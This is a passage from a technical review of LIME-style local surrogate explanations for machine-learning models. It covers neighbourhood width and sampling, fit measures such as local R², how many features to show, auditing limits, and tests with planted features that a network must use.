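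Laugel and colleagues define local fidelity as how well the surrogate reproduces the model's classes on points drawn uniformly from a ball around the input. They measure this agreement by AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. They express the ball's radius as a fraction of the distance from the input to the farthest point in the dataset. For the three inputs, LIME's local fidelity was clearly worse in small balls than in large ones, although a local explanation should be more accurate near the input.

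Their remedy is to sample around the nearest decision boundary. The algorithm generates points in growing spheres around the input until the model puts one of them in another class. It then draws the surrogate's training points uniformly from a ball around that point, so that the sample is likely to contain both classes. These are the average local fidelities on the test data:

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Sampling at the boundary |
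|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit-card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The paper's text gives an evaluation radius of 0.2 for half-moons, but the table's caption gives 0.05 for all five datasets. The text and caption agree on the other four, so the discrepancy does not affect the credit result. Tuning the width helped a lot on half-moons and very little elsewhere, and on the tennis data the tuned version scored below the default.

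A surrogate fitted to samples from the decision boundary describes what separates the two classes at the point closest to the input where the decision flips. This is probably the right place to sample for someone who wants to change a decision, but if the input is far from any boundary, the surrogate doesn't describe how the model behaves near that input.

All the models in these experiments were random forests. Laugel and colleagues say that the choice of classifier does not matter, because the methods need only a model's outputs. The methods can therefore run on a neural network, but the gain could be larger or smaller there.

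In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) used a neural network on half-moons data. They drew 2,000 points uniformly from balls of different radii around one input and fitted a logistic regression to each sample. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest ball and negative in the smaller ones, so someone who looked only at the largest ball would have got the direction of the feature's local effect wrong. The coefficients and the accuracy hardly changed between the two smallest balls.

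### When almost no copies count

LIME fails if the kernel width is too small, although these results seem to favor a small width. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME, with binning turned off, to explain a random forest for wine data. At a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

They attribute the empty explanations to LIME drawing the copies without regard to the width and only then weighting them. With a small width, almost all the weight falls on the input itself, which alone gives no information about what happens when a feature changes.

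The ridge penalty then pushes the coefficients to zero. For a single present-or-absent feature the arithmetic is short. Let Δ be the average output with the feature minus the average output without it, W₁ the total weight of the copies that have the feature, W₀ the total weight of those that lack it, and λ the strength of the penalty. The coefficient is

Δ · S / (S + λ), where S = W₁W₀ / (W₁ + W₀).

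If W₀ is tiny, S is about equal to W₀. With λ = 1 and W₀ = 0.001, a feature that moves the output by 0.7 gets a coefficient of 0.0007. The penalty shrinks large and small effects by the same factor, so even a dominant feature can get a coefficient near zero. Adding up the weights of the copies that lack a feature is a quick way to check for this problem. If the sum is small compared with λ, a coefficient near zero is weak evidence that the network ignores the feature.

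Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculated in *GLIME* how small the weights can get for images. With 20 patches and a width of 0.25, a copy that loses one patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy that loses half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one copy in 50,000 loses fewer than two patches. They also ran LIME repeatedly on 100 photographs with the image network ResNet18 and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches from each run. Even with more than 2,000 copies, only about 40% of the patches that either of two runs selected appeared in both.

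Tan and colleagues used LIME's default width for images, but they replaced its default distance, which is based on the angle between rows of ones and zeros, with the straight-line distance between those rows. With the default distance, a copy that loses half of its patches is at a distance of 0.29 and has a weight of about 0.5. The effect of a width depends on how distance is measured, so a report of a LIME explanation should state both.

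Both papers propose drawing the copies at the right distance from the start, so that no weighting is necessary. One version of GLIME draws rows of ones and zeros in proportion to their LIME weights. It converges to the same answer as LIME but needs far fewer copies. Its runs agreed almost perfectly at a width of 0.25, with an overlap of 0.998 for 1,024 copies, compared with 0.772 at a width of 0.5. But by the paper's formula, a copy at width 0.25 loses any given patch only about once in nine million draws. Nearly every copy must therefore have been the unaltered image, and the runs probably agreed because none of them contained information about single patches.

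Gaudel and colleagues avoid this by changing every feature a little in each copy. Their method, s-LIME (unrelated to a 2021 method of the same name), fades each image patch partway to black, or adds a little noise to each number in a table. It has no version for text, since a word cannot be partly present. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the slopes of the network's output at the input, if those slopes exist.

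The comparison used R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, with each method at its best width. For the image network AlexNet on a set of small colour photographs, R² rose from 0.55 with LIME to 0.84 with s-LIME. For a ResNet on one set of time series, it rose from 0.10 to 0.73. For VGG16, another image network, on handwritten digits, it stayed level (0.57 and 0.56). Part of the gain may come from s-LIME fitting a smaller, easier region.

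Slopes can also miss a dominant feature. Suppose the output rises with a feature, then levels off at 1. If the input's value for that feature is well past the point where the output levels off, the slope is zero, even though removing the feature would lower the output to 0. In a random forest, the output is flat almost everywhere, so s-LIME returns zeros at small widths, which are correct for such a small neighbourhood but useless to most readers.

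### Picking a width

There is no generally accepted rule for setting the width. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) makes this point after a simulation in which smaller widths recovered the known structure more clearly. In real use the structure is unknown, so users can't judge widths this way.

In *OptiLIME* (2020), Visani, Bagli and Chesani treat the choice of width as a trade-off between fit and stability. They expect a linear surrogate to fit better as the width shrinks, because any differentiable function is nearly linear over a small enough region. Explanations should also vary more between runs, because the weighted copies are less spread out. An experiment with a single feature showed both trends, with some noise. Their method searches for the width that best balances fit and stability.

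The argument about straightness is compatible with the wine experiment, where the fit collapsed at small widths. The argument needs a differentiable model and enough copies close to the input. Gaudel and colleagues explained a random forest, which is not differentiable, and their neighbourhood put almost no weight on any point other than the input.

The best width can also differ between inputs to the same network. For three time series that Gaudel and colleagues gave to a ResNet, the widths with the best fit were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. For a logistic regression, one width was best for all three. Tuning the width once for a whole dataset, as Laugel and colleagues did, may therefore give many inputs a poor width.

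Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates over a range of radii, rather than choosing one, and looking at how the coefficients change. They repeat the fit 500 times at each radius to see how much of the change is noise. Because a surrogate that is accurate only in a tiny ball applies to hardly any other inputs, they prefer the larger region when accuracy and simplicity are equal. The choice of radius matters little if a dominant feature keeps its sign and rank over a wide range. If the sign flips, as it did in their network, the explanation should include the radius at which it flips.

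### Surrogates that can bend

Another option is to keep a wider neighbourhood and replace the straight-line surrogate with a more flexible one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) presents HF-LIME, which uses a sum of hinge functions. A hinge function is flat up to some value of a feature and rises in a straight line after it, or falls in a straight line to that value and is flat after it. HF-LIME draws its copies from a ball around the input, a sampling method taken from LEMON, which is a linear method (Collaris et al., 2023).

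The comparison with LEMON makes it possible to separate the two changes. Shrestha and colleagues explained a neural network with three hidden layers on five tabular datasets and measured the root mean squared error, a typical gap between the surrogate's output and the network's. Averaging their results over the datasets gives:

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON (linear, local sampling) | HF-LIME (hinges, local sampling) |
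|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.173 | 0.126 |
| LIME's default | 0.569 | 0.253 | 0.241 |

At the default width, nearly all of the improvement comes from the sampling. On the breast-cancer data, LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME at this width, 0.228 against 0.287. LIME's error was 0.985, which is high for a network that outputs probabilities, since a surrogate that always output 0.5 would be off by at most 0.5. However, the test is somewhat unfair to LIME, because the test points came from the same kind of ball that the other two methods use for training, while LIME had trained on copies from elsewhere.

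Hinges are harder to interpret than linear coefficients because a feature may have several hinges, some shared with other features, and its effect depends on where the input lies. HF-LIME gives each feature a single number by adding up the coefficients of all the hinges that involve it. Taken literally, this rule can hide a dominant feature. For example, a straight line with slope 2 can be written as 2·max(0, x − 5) − 2·max(0, 5 − x) plus a constant, and the two coefficients add up to zero. It is safer to plot the fitted curve for each important feature than to rely on the sum.

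Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit a decision tree and turn it into a small neural network whose splits are gradual. They tested this method, NDT-LIME, on eight tabular datasets, using a network with four hidden layers as the model to explain. Replacing a linear surrogate with NDT-LIME raised R² from 0.297 to 0.960 on California house prices and from 0.243 to 0.577 on handwritten digits. On house prices from Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate scored higher, at 0.865 against 0.713. GLIME, which keeps a linear surrogate and changes the sampling, beat NDT-LIME on Ames and on breast cancer. An ordinary decision tree already reached 0.890 on the California data, so the gradual splits account for only a small part of that gain.

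The drawback appeared on the digits data, where the similarity between explanations from repeated runs, which is 1 if they all point the same way, fell from 0.980 to 0.816. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that more variation increases the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but this helps little when a reader has only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is the most faithful one.

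They also say that a person can follow the tree from root to leaf and read off rules. This works with an ordinary tree because each input takes exactly one path. With gradual splits, the surrogate is itself a smaller neural network, and an input goes partly down every branch, so the rule for one path only approximates what the surrogate computes. A person who wants readable rules may do better with an ordinary tree, even though it fits less closely.

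### Copies that could not occur

All of these methods depend on the network's outputs for altered inputs, some of which could never occur. LIME, for example, samples each column of a table independently, so some altered copies may describe very tall people who weigh almost nothing. Training data doesn't include such cases, so the network's outputs for them may be unreliable.

As an extreme case, suppose that two columns, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every training row, and that the network has learned f = 11x₁ − 10x₂. On real rows, this is the same as f = x₁. A linear surrogate fitted to samples in which the two columns vary independently correctly has slopes of 11 and −10. A reader would see two dominant features with opposite effects, even though on real rows those effects cancel to leave only x₁.

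Even with realistic copies, if x₁ and x₂ always change together, the data cannot separate their effects, and any two slopes that add up to 1 fit equally well. Whoever asks for the explanation has to choose between learning how the function responds to each column alone, including on impossible inputs, and learning how the output varies over real cases, where the division of credit between correlated features is partly arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey therefore call locality a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should stand in for nearby alternatives. One method they discuss, MAPLE, uses real training rows as the neighbourhood and weights them with an ensemble of decision trees.

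Interpretable Machine Learning's *LIME Pitfalls*, a set of university course slides, explains that sampling from the training data works only if enough rows are near the input. Realistic new rows are difficult to generate when there are many features or a mix of numbers and categories. The slides also describe an attack, published by Slack and colleagues in 2020, in which a developer adds a detector for unrealistic inputs to a biased model and sends those inputs to a harmless model. LIME's altered copies of the input mostly go to the harmless model, so the explanation does not show the feature that dominates real decisions.

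In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues propose LINEX, a method meant to work without realistic copies of the input, because learning what realistic data look like is demanding and sometimes impossible. LINEX fits a linear model to each of several neighbourhoods of the same input and adds the models together, with a cap on each coefficient. If a feature pushes the output up in one neighbourhood and down in another, the two coefficients reach opposite caps and cancel. If the neighbourhoods agree on the direction, LINEX keeps the smaller effect. Its explanations are much more consistent between similar inputs than LIME's, which matters when people act on them. But a feature can be dominant because the input sits at a turning point. If a patient's risk rises when body temperature goes either up or down, LINEX will tend to drop temperature from the explanation.

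Deleting words from a text also produces unnatural inputs. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to fill the gaps, so that every copy is a fluent sentence. Half of the 20 copies are meant to keep the predicted class and half to change it. The method was tested on 150 short texts with classifiers based on BERT, a language network. AUC was used again, this time to measure how well the attributions ranked the words that human annotators had marked as important. Replacing LIME with LIME-LLM raised the AUC from 0.510 to 0.681 for sentiment, from 0.336 to 0.627 for toxic posts, and from 0.255 to 0.598 for ungrammatical sentences.

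These scores measure plausibility, because the annotators marked the words that mattered to them and could not know which words the network used. Broken text does not explain LIME's low scores. If the copies carried no information, LIME should rank the words randomly and score near 0.5, but a score of 0.255 means that it consistently put the marked words near the bottom. Mixed-up signs or classes could cause this. Mihaila and colleagues also report running LIME at a default width of 0.75, but the documented default for text is 25, so a very narrow neighbourhood may have weakened the baseline.

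When a language model supplies fluent replacements, a word's coefficient depends partly on what replaces it. If the model replaces "terrible" with "great", the change in output reflects both removing "terrible" and adding "great". For a dominant word, the replacement's effect can be a large part of the coefficient, so the replacements belong in the report along with the width and the distance.

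## Judging the fit score and deciding how many features to show

If one feature causes most of the variation in the network's outputs, a surrogate that gets that feature right will have a close to perfect fit score, even if it is wrong about every other feature. We learn more from a poor score, because it shows that the surrogate does not reproduce the network's outputs near the input.

### Local error and local R²

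Local error is the gap between the surrogate's output and the network's. At the input, it is a single number. Over a neighbourhood, people usually report the root mean squared error. They square the gap for each altered copy, average the squares using the copies' weights, and take the square root, which gives a result in the same units as the network's output. Laugel and colleagues' local fidelity measures only how well the surrogate separates the network's classes.

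Local R² compares the error with how much the network's outputs vary:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ π(z) · (f(z) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the weighted average of the network's outputs. A surrogate that matches the network's output on every copy scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0. The score can be negative on copies that were not used to fit the surrogate.

The two measures can disagree. If the network's outputs all lie between 0.50 and 0.51, a surrogate that always returns their average is never off by more than 0.01, but its R² is 0. An explanation should therefore come with both numbers.

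### What a low score rules out

A low R² means the surrogate is too inaccurate to use for predicting the network's outputs for the altered copies. It doesn't show which coefficients are misleading, or that the features are unimportant. In the earlier example, where the network outputs 1 if exactly one of two words is present, R² is zero when the altered copies are weighted equally, even though both words are dominant.

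*On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) gives an example of a misleading explanation with a poor fit. Hall simulated data in which four features determined the class and eight were noise, and flipped about 15% of the labels. He trained a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees, and explained three of its outputs with LIME.

| Model's output | Surrogate's output | Local R² |
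|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

In the first explanation, the four real features outweighed the noise features. In the third, a noise feature received the largest contribution. Hall points out that LIME may not have caused this, since the model itself could have learned to respond to the noise. The error at the input would not have revealed the problem, because it was only 0.04 in the third explanation and 0.17 in the second. The third surrogate's constant was 0.76, so little of the output at that input was left for the features to account for.

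Hall finds a poor fit useful because it often means that the model is strongly curved near the input or that its features interact. He suggests trying binned features, adding combinations of features by hand, or using another kind of surrogate.

Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, used the R² formula above to assess LIME on two neural networks. One detected faults in a power system from three currents and three voltages, and the other predicted the energy use of buildings. They report that LIME worked well for fault detection and badly for energy use, but they don't give the R² values. They attribute the bad fit to a very non-linear relation between building type and energy use.

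Only the energy network had dominant features. Its average SHAP attributions were 2.40 for "residential" and 2.38 for "commercial", while the next feature had only 0.51. In the fault network, the averages for all six features were between 0.07 and 0.13. A few dominant features therefore don't guarantee that a linear surrogate will fit well.

Nanduri and colleagues also report SHAP fidelity scores of 1.00 for fault detection and 0.998 for energy use. These scores measure whether the attributions and the base value add up to the network's output for each input, which SHAP is designed to make them do. A reader who mistook 0.998 for a LIME score would badly misjudge the energy explanations.

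### Why a dominant feature makes a high score weak evidence

A made-up network with three features shows the problem. Each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is removed, and the output is the logistic function of 8z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 4. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), turns any score s into a probability between 0 and 1. These are the outputs for the eight combinations:

| | Neither z₂ nor z₃ | One of them | Both |
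|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ removed | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.119 |
| z₁ present | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

If all eight combinations have equal weight, each coefficient is again the difference between the average outputs with and without the feature. For z₁ this is 0.992 − 0.058 = 0.934. For z₂ and z₃ it is 0.539 − 0.510 = 0.029. The ratio of the z₁ coefficient to either of the others is 32 to 1, although the ratio of the network's internal weights is 8 to 1.

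We can compare this surrogate with two worse ones. The first leaves out z₂ and z₃. The second shows z₂ lowering the output when it actually raises it. In both, the constant makes the average output correct.

| Surrogate | R² | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All three features | 0.999 | 0.017 |
| z₁ alone | 0.997 | 0.027 |
| All three, with the sign of z₂ reversed | 0.995 | 0.034 |

Most people would readily accept any of these R² values. The score barely changes because the three features vary independently and each is present in half of the copies, which makes each feature's share of R² proportional to its squared coefficient. With coefficients in a ratio of 32 to 1, z₁ contributes about 1,000 times as much to R² as z₂ does. The root mean squared error is slightly more informative, since it doubles when the sign is wrong and can be compared with the coefficient of 0.029.

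The ratio rises from 8:1 to 32:1 because the logistic function saturates, flattening out near 0 and 1. Adding z₂ always raises the score by 1. That raises the output by 0.072 when z₁ is absent and z₃ is present, but by only 0.004 when both are present. Adding z₁ moves the score across the steep middle of the function, so it always changes the output by at least 0.878. At the input, where all three features are present, removing z₁ changes the output about 200 times as much as removing z₂ does.

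We can avoid saturation by fitting the surrogate to the score instead of the probability. If only the probability p is available, the score is log(p / (1 − p)), unless the software has rounded p to 0 or 1. In this example the score is exactly linear, so the surrogate's coefficients are 8, 1 and 1, and R² is 1. R² falls to 0.970 if the surrogate uses only z₁, and to 0.939 if it uses all three features but reverses the sign of z₂. Dominance alone can therefore keep R² high when a sign is wrong, and saturation makes the error even harder to detect.

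Both ratios are valid. The coefficients for the probability describe average changes in the output that people see, and those for the score describe how the network weighs the features before applying the logistic function. Anyone presenting an explanation should state which of the two it describes, particularly when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

A surrogate can also have a high fit score without capturing what makes the network better than a simple model. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports linear surrogates that closely matched a network's outputs but did not reproduce its accuracy gains over simpler models. Some predicted the data less well than a linear model trained directly on it.

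### Scoring the surrogate without its top feature

R² uses a very weak competitor, a surrogate that always returns the average. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a more general score that lets the user choose the competitor:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's mean squared error) / (competitor's mean squared error)

Burger used a constant as the competitor, but we can also use a surrogate that contains only the dominant feature. The skill then measures how much of the remaining variation the other features explain. In the logistic example, the correct surrogate has a skill of 0.60 and the one with the reversed sign has −0.60, a difference of 1.2, while their R² values differ by 0.004.

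Another way is to compute R² only on copies that keep the dominant feature. This suits a reader who wants to know what the minor features do in the actual input. On the four combinations that contain z₁, the surrogate with an overall R² of 0.999 has an R² of −6.0, so it predicts far worse than a constant would. Its coefficient of 0.029 for z₂ is an average over copies with and without z₁, but z₂ has little effect when z₁ is present. A new surrogate fitted to these four combinations gives z₂ and z₃ coefficients of about 0.008 each and has an R² of 0.91.

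If the outputs hardly vary once the dominant feature is fixed, both scores may reflect noise. The person explaining the output should check whether the remaining variation is large enough to matter before worrying about a poor score.

### Scoring on new altered copies

Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating an explanation's faithfulness on the altered copies it was fitted to and showing the estimate to the user. LIME's software returns R² as this estimate. But a surrogate can fit chance patterns in the copies it learns from, so new copies give a fairer test. If an output varies at random and k features have no effect on it, an ordinary least-squares fit to n equally weighted copies still has an expected R² of k / (n − 1). That is 0.002 for ten features and 5,000 copies, but 0.5 for 50 features and 101 copies. A narrow kernel makes this worse because only a few copies carry much weight.

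Scoring the fit on new copies matters even more for flexible surrogates, because a deep enough decision tree can memorise the copies it learns from, and a score near 1 on those copies would mean little. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene explained four classifiers of network traffic, none of them a neural network. The usual linear surrogate had an R² as low as 0.047, while decision-tree surrogates reached almost 1. In one case with a near-perfect score, the top-ten feature lists from repeated runs had an average overlap of only 0.71, where 1 means identical lists.

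The features can be poor even when the fit is excellent. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, trained networks on handwritten digits and film reviews, then added noise to the features available to LIME while keeping the networks' inputs clean. LIME's surrogates reproduced the networks' decisions almost perfectly at every noise level, and also when a random part of the features was missing. One likely reason is that LIME fits a separate surrogate for each input, so the surrogate's constant term can supply much of the output.

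The fit score also depends on how close the new copies are to the input. Burger trained a neural network on half-moons data and chose 50 inputs near its decision boundary. For each one, he fitted a logistic regression to 3,000 altered copies and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The mean squared error was 0.054 over all the new copies but 0.109 over those closest to the input, and the skill relative to a constant was 0.74 overall but 0.26 close to the input. Only 4.3% of the copies were that close, so they hardly affected the overall score. A separate score for the closest copies would show this poorer fit, as would the error at the input itself, which averaged 0.19.

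Surrogates with similar fit scores can give different explanations, even when they are scored on new data. Burger also explained a random forest's outputs for 250 inputs from census data, and scored the surrogates on nearby real rows. Shuffling each column of the altered copies separately left the mean squared error almost unchanged, at 0.0066 instead of 0.0064, but changed the top feature in 20% of the explanations. Simply drawing a new sample in the same way changed the top feature in 8%. When two features are nearly tied for first place, the fit score cannot determine which one should rank first.

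### How many features to show

By default, LIME lists at most ten features for a row of a table. For an image, its standard display shows up to five patches that favour the class and leaves out patches that count against it. These are display choices, and the network may use many more features.

Feature selection drops minor features because they improve the fit only slightly. Forward selection adds the feature that improves the fit most at each step. In the logistic example, z₁ raises R² from 0 to 0.997, and z₂ then adds only 0.001. The lasso starts with a penalty large enough to make every coefficient zero, then lowers it. With equal weights, z₂ and z₃ can enter only once the penalty has fallen to 1/32 of the value at which z₁ enters. A one-feature explanation would therefore suggest that the network ignores z₂ and z₃, although it uses both in every copy.

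Dropping features can also change the coefficients of those that remain. This doesn't happen in the logistic example, because the three features vary independently. But Ribeiro and colleagues choose at random how many words each copy keeps, so words tend to be present or absent together. Suppose that one word adds 0.5 to the output and thirty others add 0.01 each. If every number of kept words is equally likely and all copies have equal weight, a surrogate that uses only the first word gives it a coefficient of 0.6. The extra 0.1 is a third of the thirty words' combined effect, so the short list overstates the dominant word's effect.

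A short list of features is easier to read, and Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can understand an explanation with hundreds of weights. But it may not be enough to reproduce the decision. Luss and Dhurandhar (2021), in *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, made LIME lists of different lengths for two neural networks and checked whether the networks still predicted the original class from the listed features alone.

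| Newsgroup posts: words listed | Original class kept | Photographs of faces: patches listed | Original class kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.3 | 95.5% | 161.7 | 52.1% |
| 14.2 | 95.5% | 68.4 | 47.9% |
| 6.7 | 86.4% | 21.1 | 38.3% |
| 3.7 | 63.6% | 5.6 | 26.6% |

For the posts, cutting the list from 36 words to 14 did not worsen the result on this measure, but cutting it to about four made it much worse. The photographs are harder to interpret, since the class stayed the same only half the time even with 162 patches. LIME's lists can include features that are evidence against the class, and a face with most of its patches missing is an unusual input, so a changed class does not prove that the list was wrong. Other tests that remove features from the network's input have the same problem.

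Gaudel and colleagues describe two measures that are useful when the important features are known. Recall is the share of important features that appear in the explanation's list, and precision is the share of listed features that are important. Adding features to the list never lowers recall, but it often lowers precision. When one feature dominates, a list of one feature can have perfect precision but very low recall.

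Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest letting the user's needs decide whether simplicity and fit are fixed requirements or can be traded off against each other. A doctor with a minute to spare might limit the explanation to five features and accept whatever fit that gives, while an engineer looking for errors might require a minimum fit and accept a longer list. When one feature dominates, the engineer should base that requirement on how much the explanation improves on using the dominant feature alone, because that feature would be enough to meet a requirement on R².

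Another option is to show several lists. Luss and Dhurandhar's method produces a sequence of shrinking explanations, each contained in the one before and sufficient for the original class. They asked 37 people with quantitative backgrounds to work out which of two models had recognised a handwritten digit as a particular number. Participants were right 58.9% of the time with the sequences and 43.5% with LIME. The sequences came from a different method, so the study does not show that extra length alone would improve LIME.

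A short list of features should include a line summarizing the omitted ones, calculated from a surrogate that includes all the features. For the text with thirty minor words, the line could be "30 other words, +0.30 together, none above 0.01". Readers can then see that the minor words together matter more than half as much as the dominant one. If some omitted effects are negative, the line should give the positive and negative totals separately, because large effects could cancel out to a sum near zero. The R² of the short list and the R² of the full surrogate should appear next to this line.

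### What an outsider can verify from samples

Only someone who can run the network on altered copies of an input can do these checks. A group of rejected job applicants usually has only its members' data, the decisions and the explanations they received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what such a group could verify by pooling this information.

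A local explanation can be treated as a region around the input and a simple classifier that should match the model there. The local loss is the share of real cases in the region on which the classifier and the model disagree. An auditor chooses a tolerable local loss and estimates how many explanations exceed it. This requires several known cases in the same region, so that the auditor can test one person's explanation on others.

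Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed to audit explanations grows in roughly inverse proportion to the share of the data in the smallest region. With fewer cases, any auditor will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and explainer. If the regions are reasonably large, an auditor can get a good estimate by splitting the cases in two and testing the explanations for one half on the other half.

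The regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. For any input on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either has a local loss of at least one sixth or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion. They conclude that a third-party auditor would need more access to the model. Their framework covers LIME but not Shapley values, which do not come with a region or a local classifier.

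They also stress that a low local loss is necessary but not sufficient for trust. For example, if the logistic network assigns classes by whether its output exceeds 0.5, the class depends only on the dominant feature, z₁. All three surrogates in the earlier comparison then have a local loss of zero, including the one with the wrong sign for z₂. An auditor who sees only the classes could not detect that error, no matter how many cases they examined.

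## Testing the explainer with a planted feature that the network must use

An explanation can have a good fit score and still name the wrong features. To test whether it names the right ones, we need a network whose dominant feature we already know. We can get one by planting a feature, which means adding something to the training data that a network has to use to reach high accuracy. A faithful explanation of that network must point to the planted feature.

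### Why high accuracy proves that the network uses the feature

If every photograph of one bird species has a watermark, a network can still ignore the watermark and tell the species apart by the birds' appearance. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoid this by changing the labels first. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then add the watermark according to the new labels, for example to every photograph whose new label is "positive".

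A network that ignores the watermark can at best identify the original class perfectly and then bet that the label stayed the same, or that it flipped. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most

max(r, 1 − r).

If r = 0.8, a network that ignores the watermark can reach at most 80% accuracy, so one that reaches 95% must be using the watermark. If r = 0.5, the new labels are random and unrelated to the birds, and the limit is 50%. If r = 1, the limit is 100%, so even perfect accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses the watermark.

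On a small test set, a network can beat the limit by luck. With 20 photographs and coin-toss labels, guessing gets 12 or more right about a quarter of the time. With 200 photographs, the chance of getting at least 190 right is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a network with 95% accuracy is certainly using the watermark. It may still ignore the watermark on some photographs, but it would get only about half of those right, so they can't make up much more than 10% of the test set.

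A network can also use the absence of a mark as evidence. Suppose positive photographs have a watermark at the top edge and negative ones have it at the bottom edge. A network could look only at the top edge and return "negative" whenever the watermark is missing there. A correct explanation of a negative output would then highlight the empty top edge, and a test that accepts only the bottom edge would wrongly fail it. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution to any place where a mark could have appeared in either class.

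### Five kinds of mark on bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on pairs of easily confused bird species. Each species had 1,000 training and 100 test photographs. The planted mark was a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, or a small watermark reading "IMG" and four digits. With r = 0.5 and marks only on the positive class, they trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species and a random kind of mark. They compared explanation methods only on the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% test accuracy.

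The score is the sum of the absolute attributions inside the region where the mark can appear, divided by the sum over the whole image. A perfect explanation should score about 100% whatever the region's size, while a map that spreads attribution at random scores the fraction of the image that the region covers.

None of the five methods consistently scored near 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, about halfway between the scores of a random map and a perfect one. This version of SHAP uses the network's gradients, so versions that use only its outputs may score differently. LIME did worse overall than SHAP. Zhou and colleagues ran it with its default settings and plotted its scores without stating an average.

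LIME alters a photograph by greying out parts of it, so it cannot add a watermark that is missing. When it explains an unmarked photograph, none of its altered copies contains the watermark, which is the only thing that would change the class. The explanation can therefore easily mislead a reader about why the output was negative.

A low score does not always mean that an explanation is useless, because the measure adds up noise across patches. Suppose LIME gives 0.9 to the single patch that contains the mark and ±0.01 to each of 49 other patches of the same size. The marked patch's attribution is 90 times as large as any other patch's, but its share of the total absolute attribution is only 65%. This explanation would still be useful to someone who reads only the top of the list. An average score of 69% could come from many such cases, or from a mixture of very good and very bad explanations.

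Zhou and colleagues also followed networks through training, when rising accuracy must mean that the network uses the mark more. The mark's share of attribution rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. For the other combinations of explainer and mark, the trend was weak or noisy. They also varied the marks' visibility, for example by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. Again, only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent trend, and it did worse on faint watermarks, which are the ones people most need help finding.

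The third variation raised r from 0.5 to 1, which made the birds themselves informative again. The mark then has no single correct share, so Zhou and colleagues derived a range by applying Shapley's rule to accuracy. With r = 0.8 and a perfect network, the mark raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if it enters first. If the rest of the photograph enters first, it raises accuracy to at most 80%, and the mark adds at least 20 points. The mark's average contribution is therefore at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70%. In general, its share is at least 1.5 − r. For watermarks, the share SHAP gave the mark fell as r rose, as it should, but there was no such trend for the other marks.

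These last results are harder to interpret than those at r = 0.5. The calculation includes how much the mark reveals about the label, so at r = 1 it gives the mark at least half the credit even if the network doesn't use it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is counterintuitive. An explanation outside the range at high r may therefore still be faithful to the network.

### Planted words

A dominant feature can also be spread over many words. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones. Networks trained on these reviews reached over 97% accuracy. They tested attention weights, which set how much each word counts in a later step of some text networks and which people often read as explanations. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and should have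 received nearly all of the attention, but they received 10.3% on average over 11 training runs.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested LIME and several gradient methods on text. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut that the explanation method should be able to find.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut, let it determine the label, and add these texts to the training data. Make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
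3. Train one network on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first network gets almost everything right on the shortcut test set and that the second only guesses.
5. Rank the words of each test text with each explanation method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted words.

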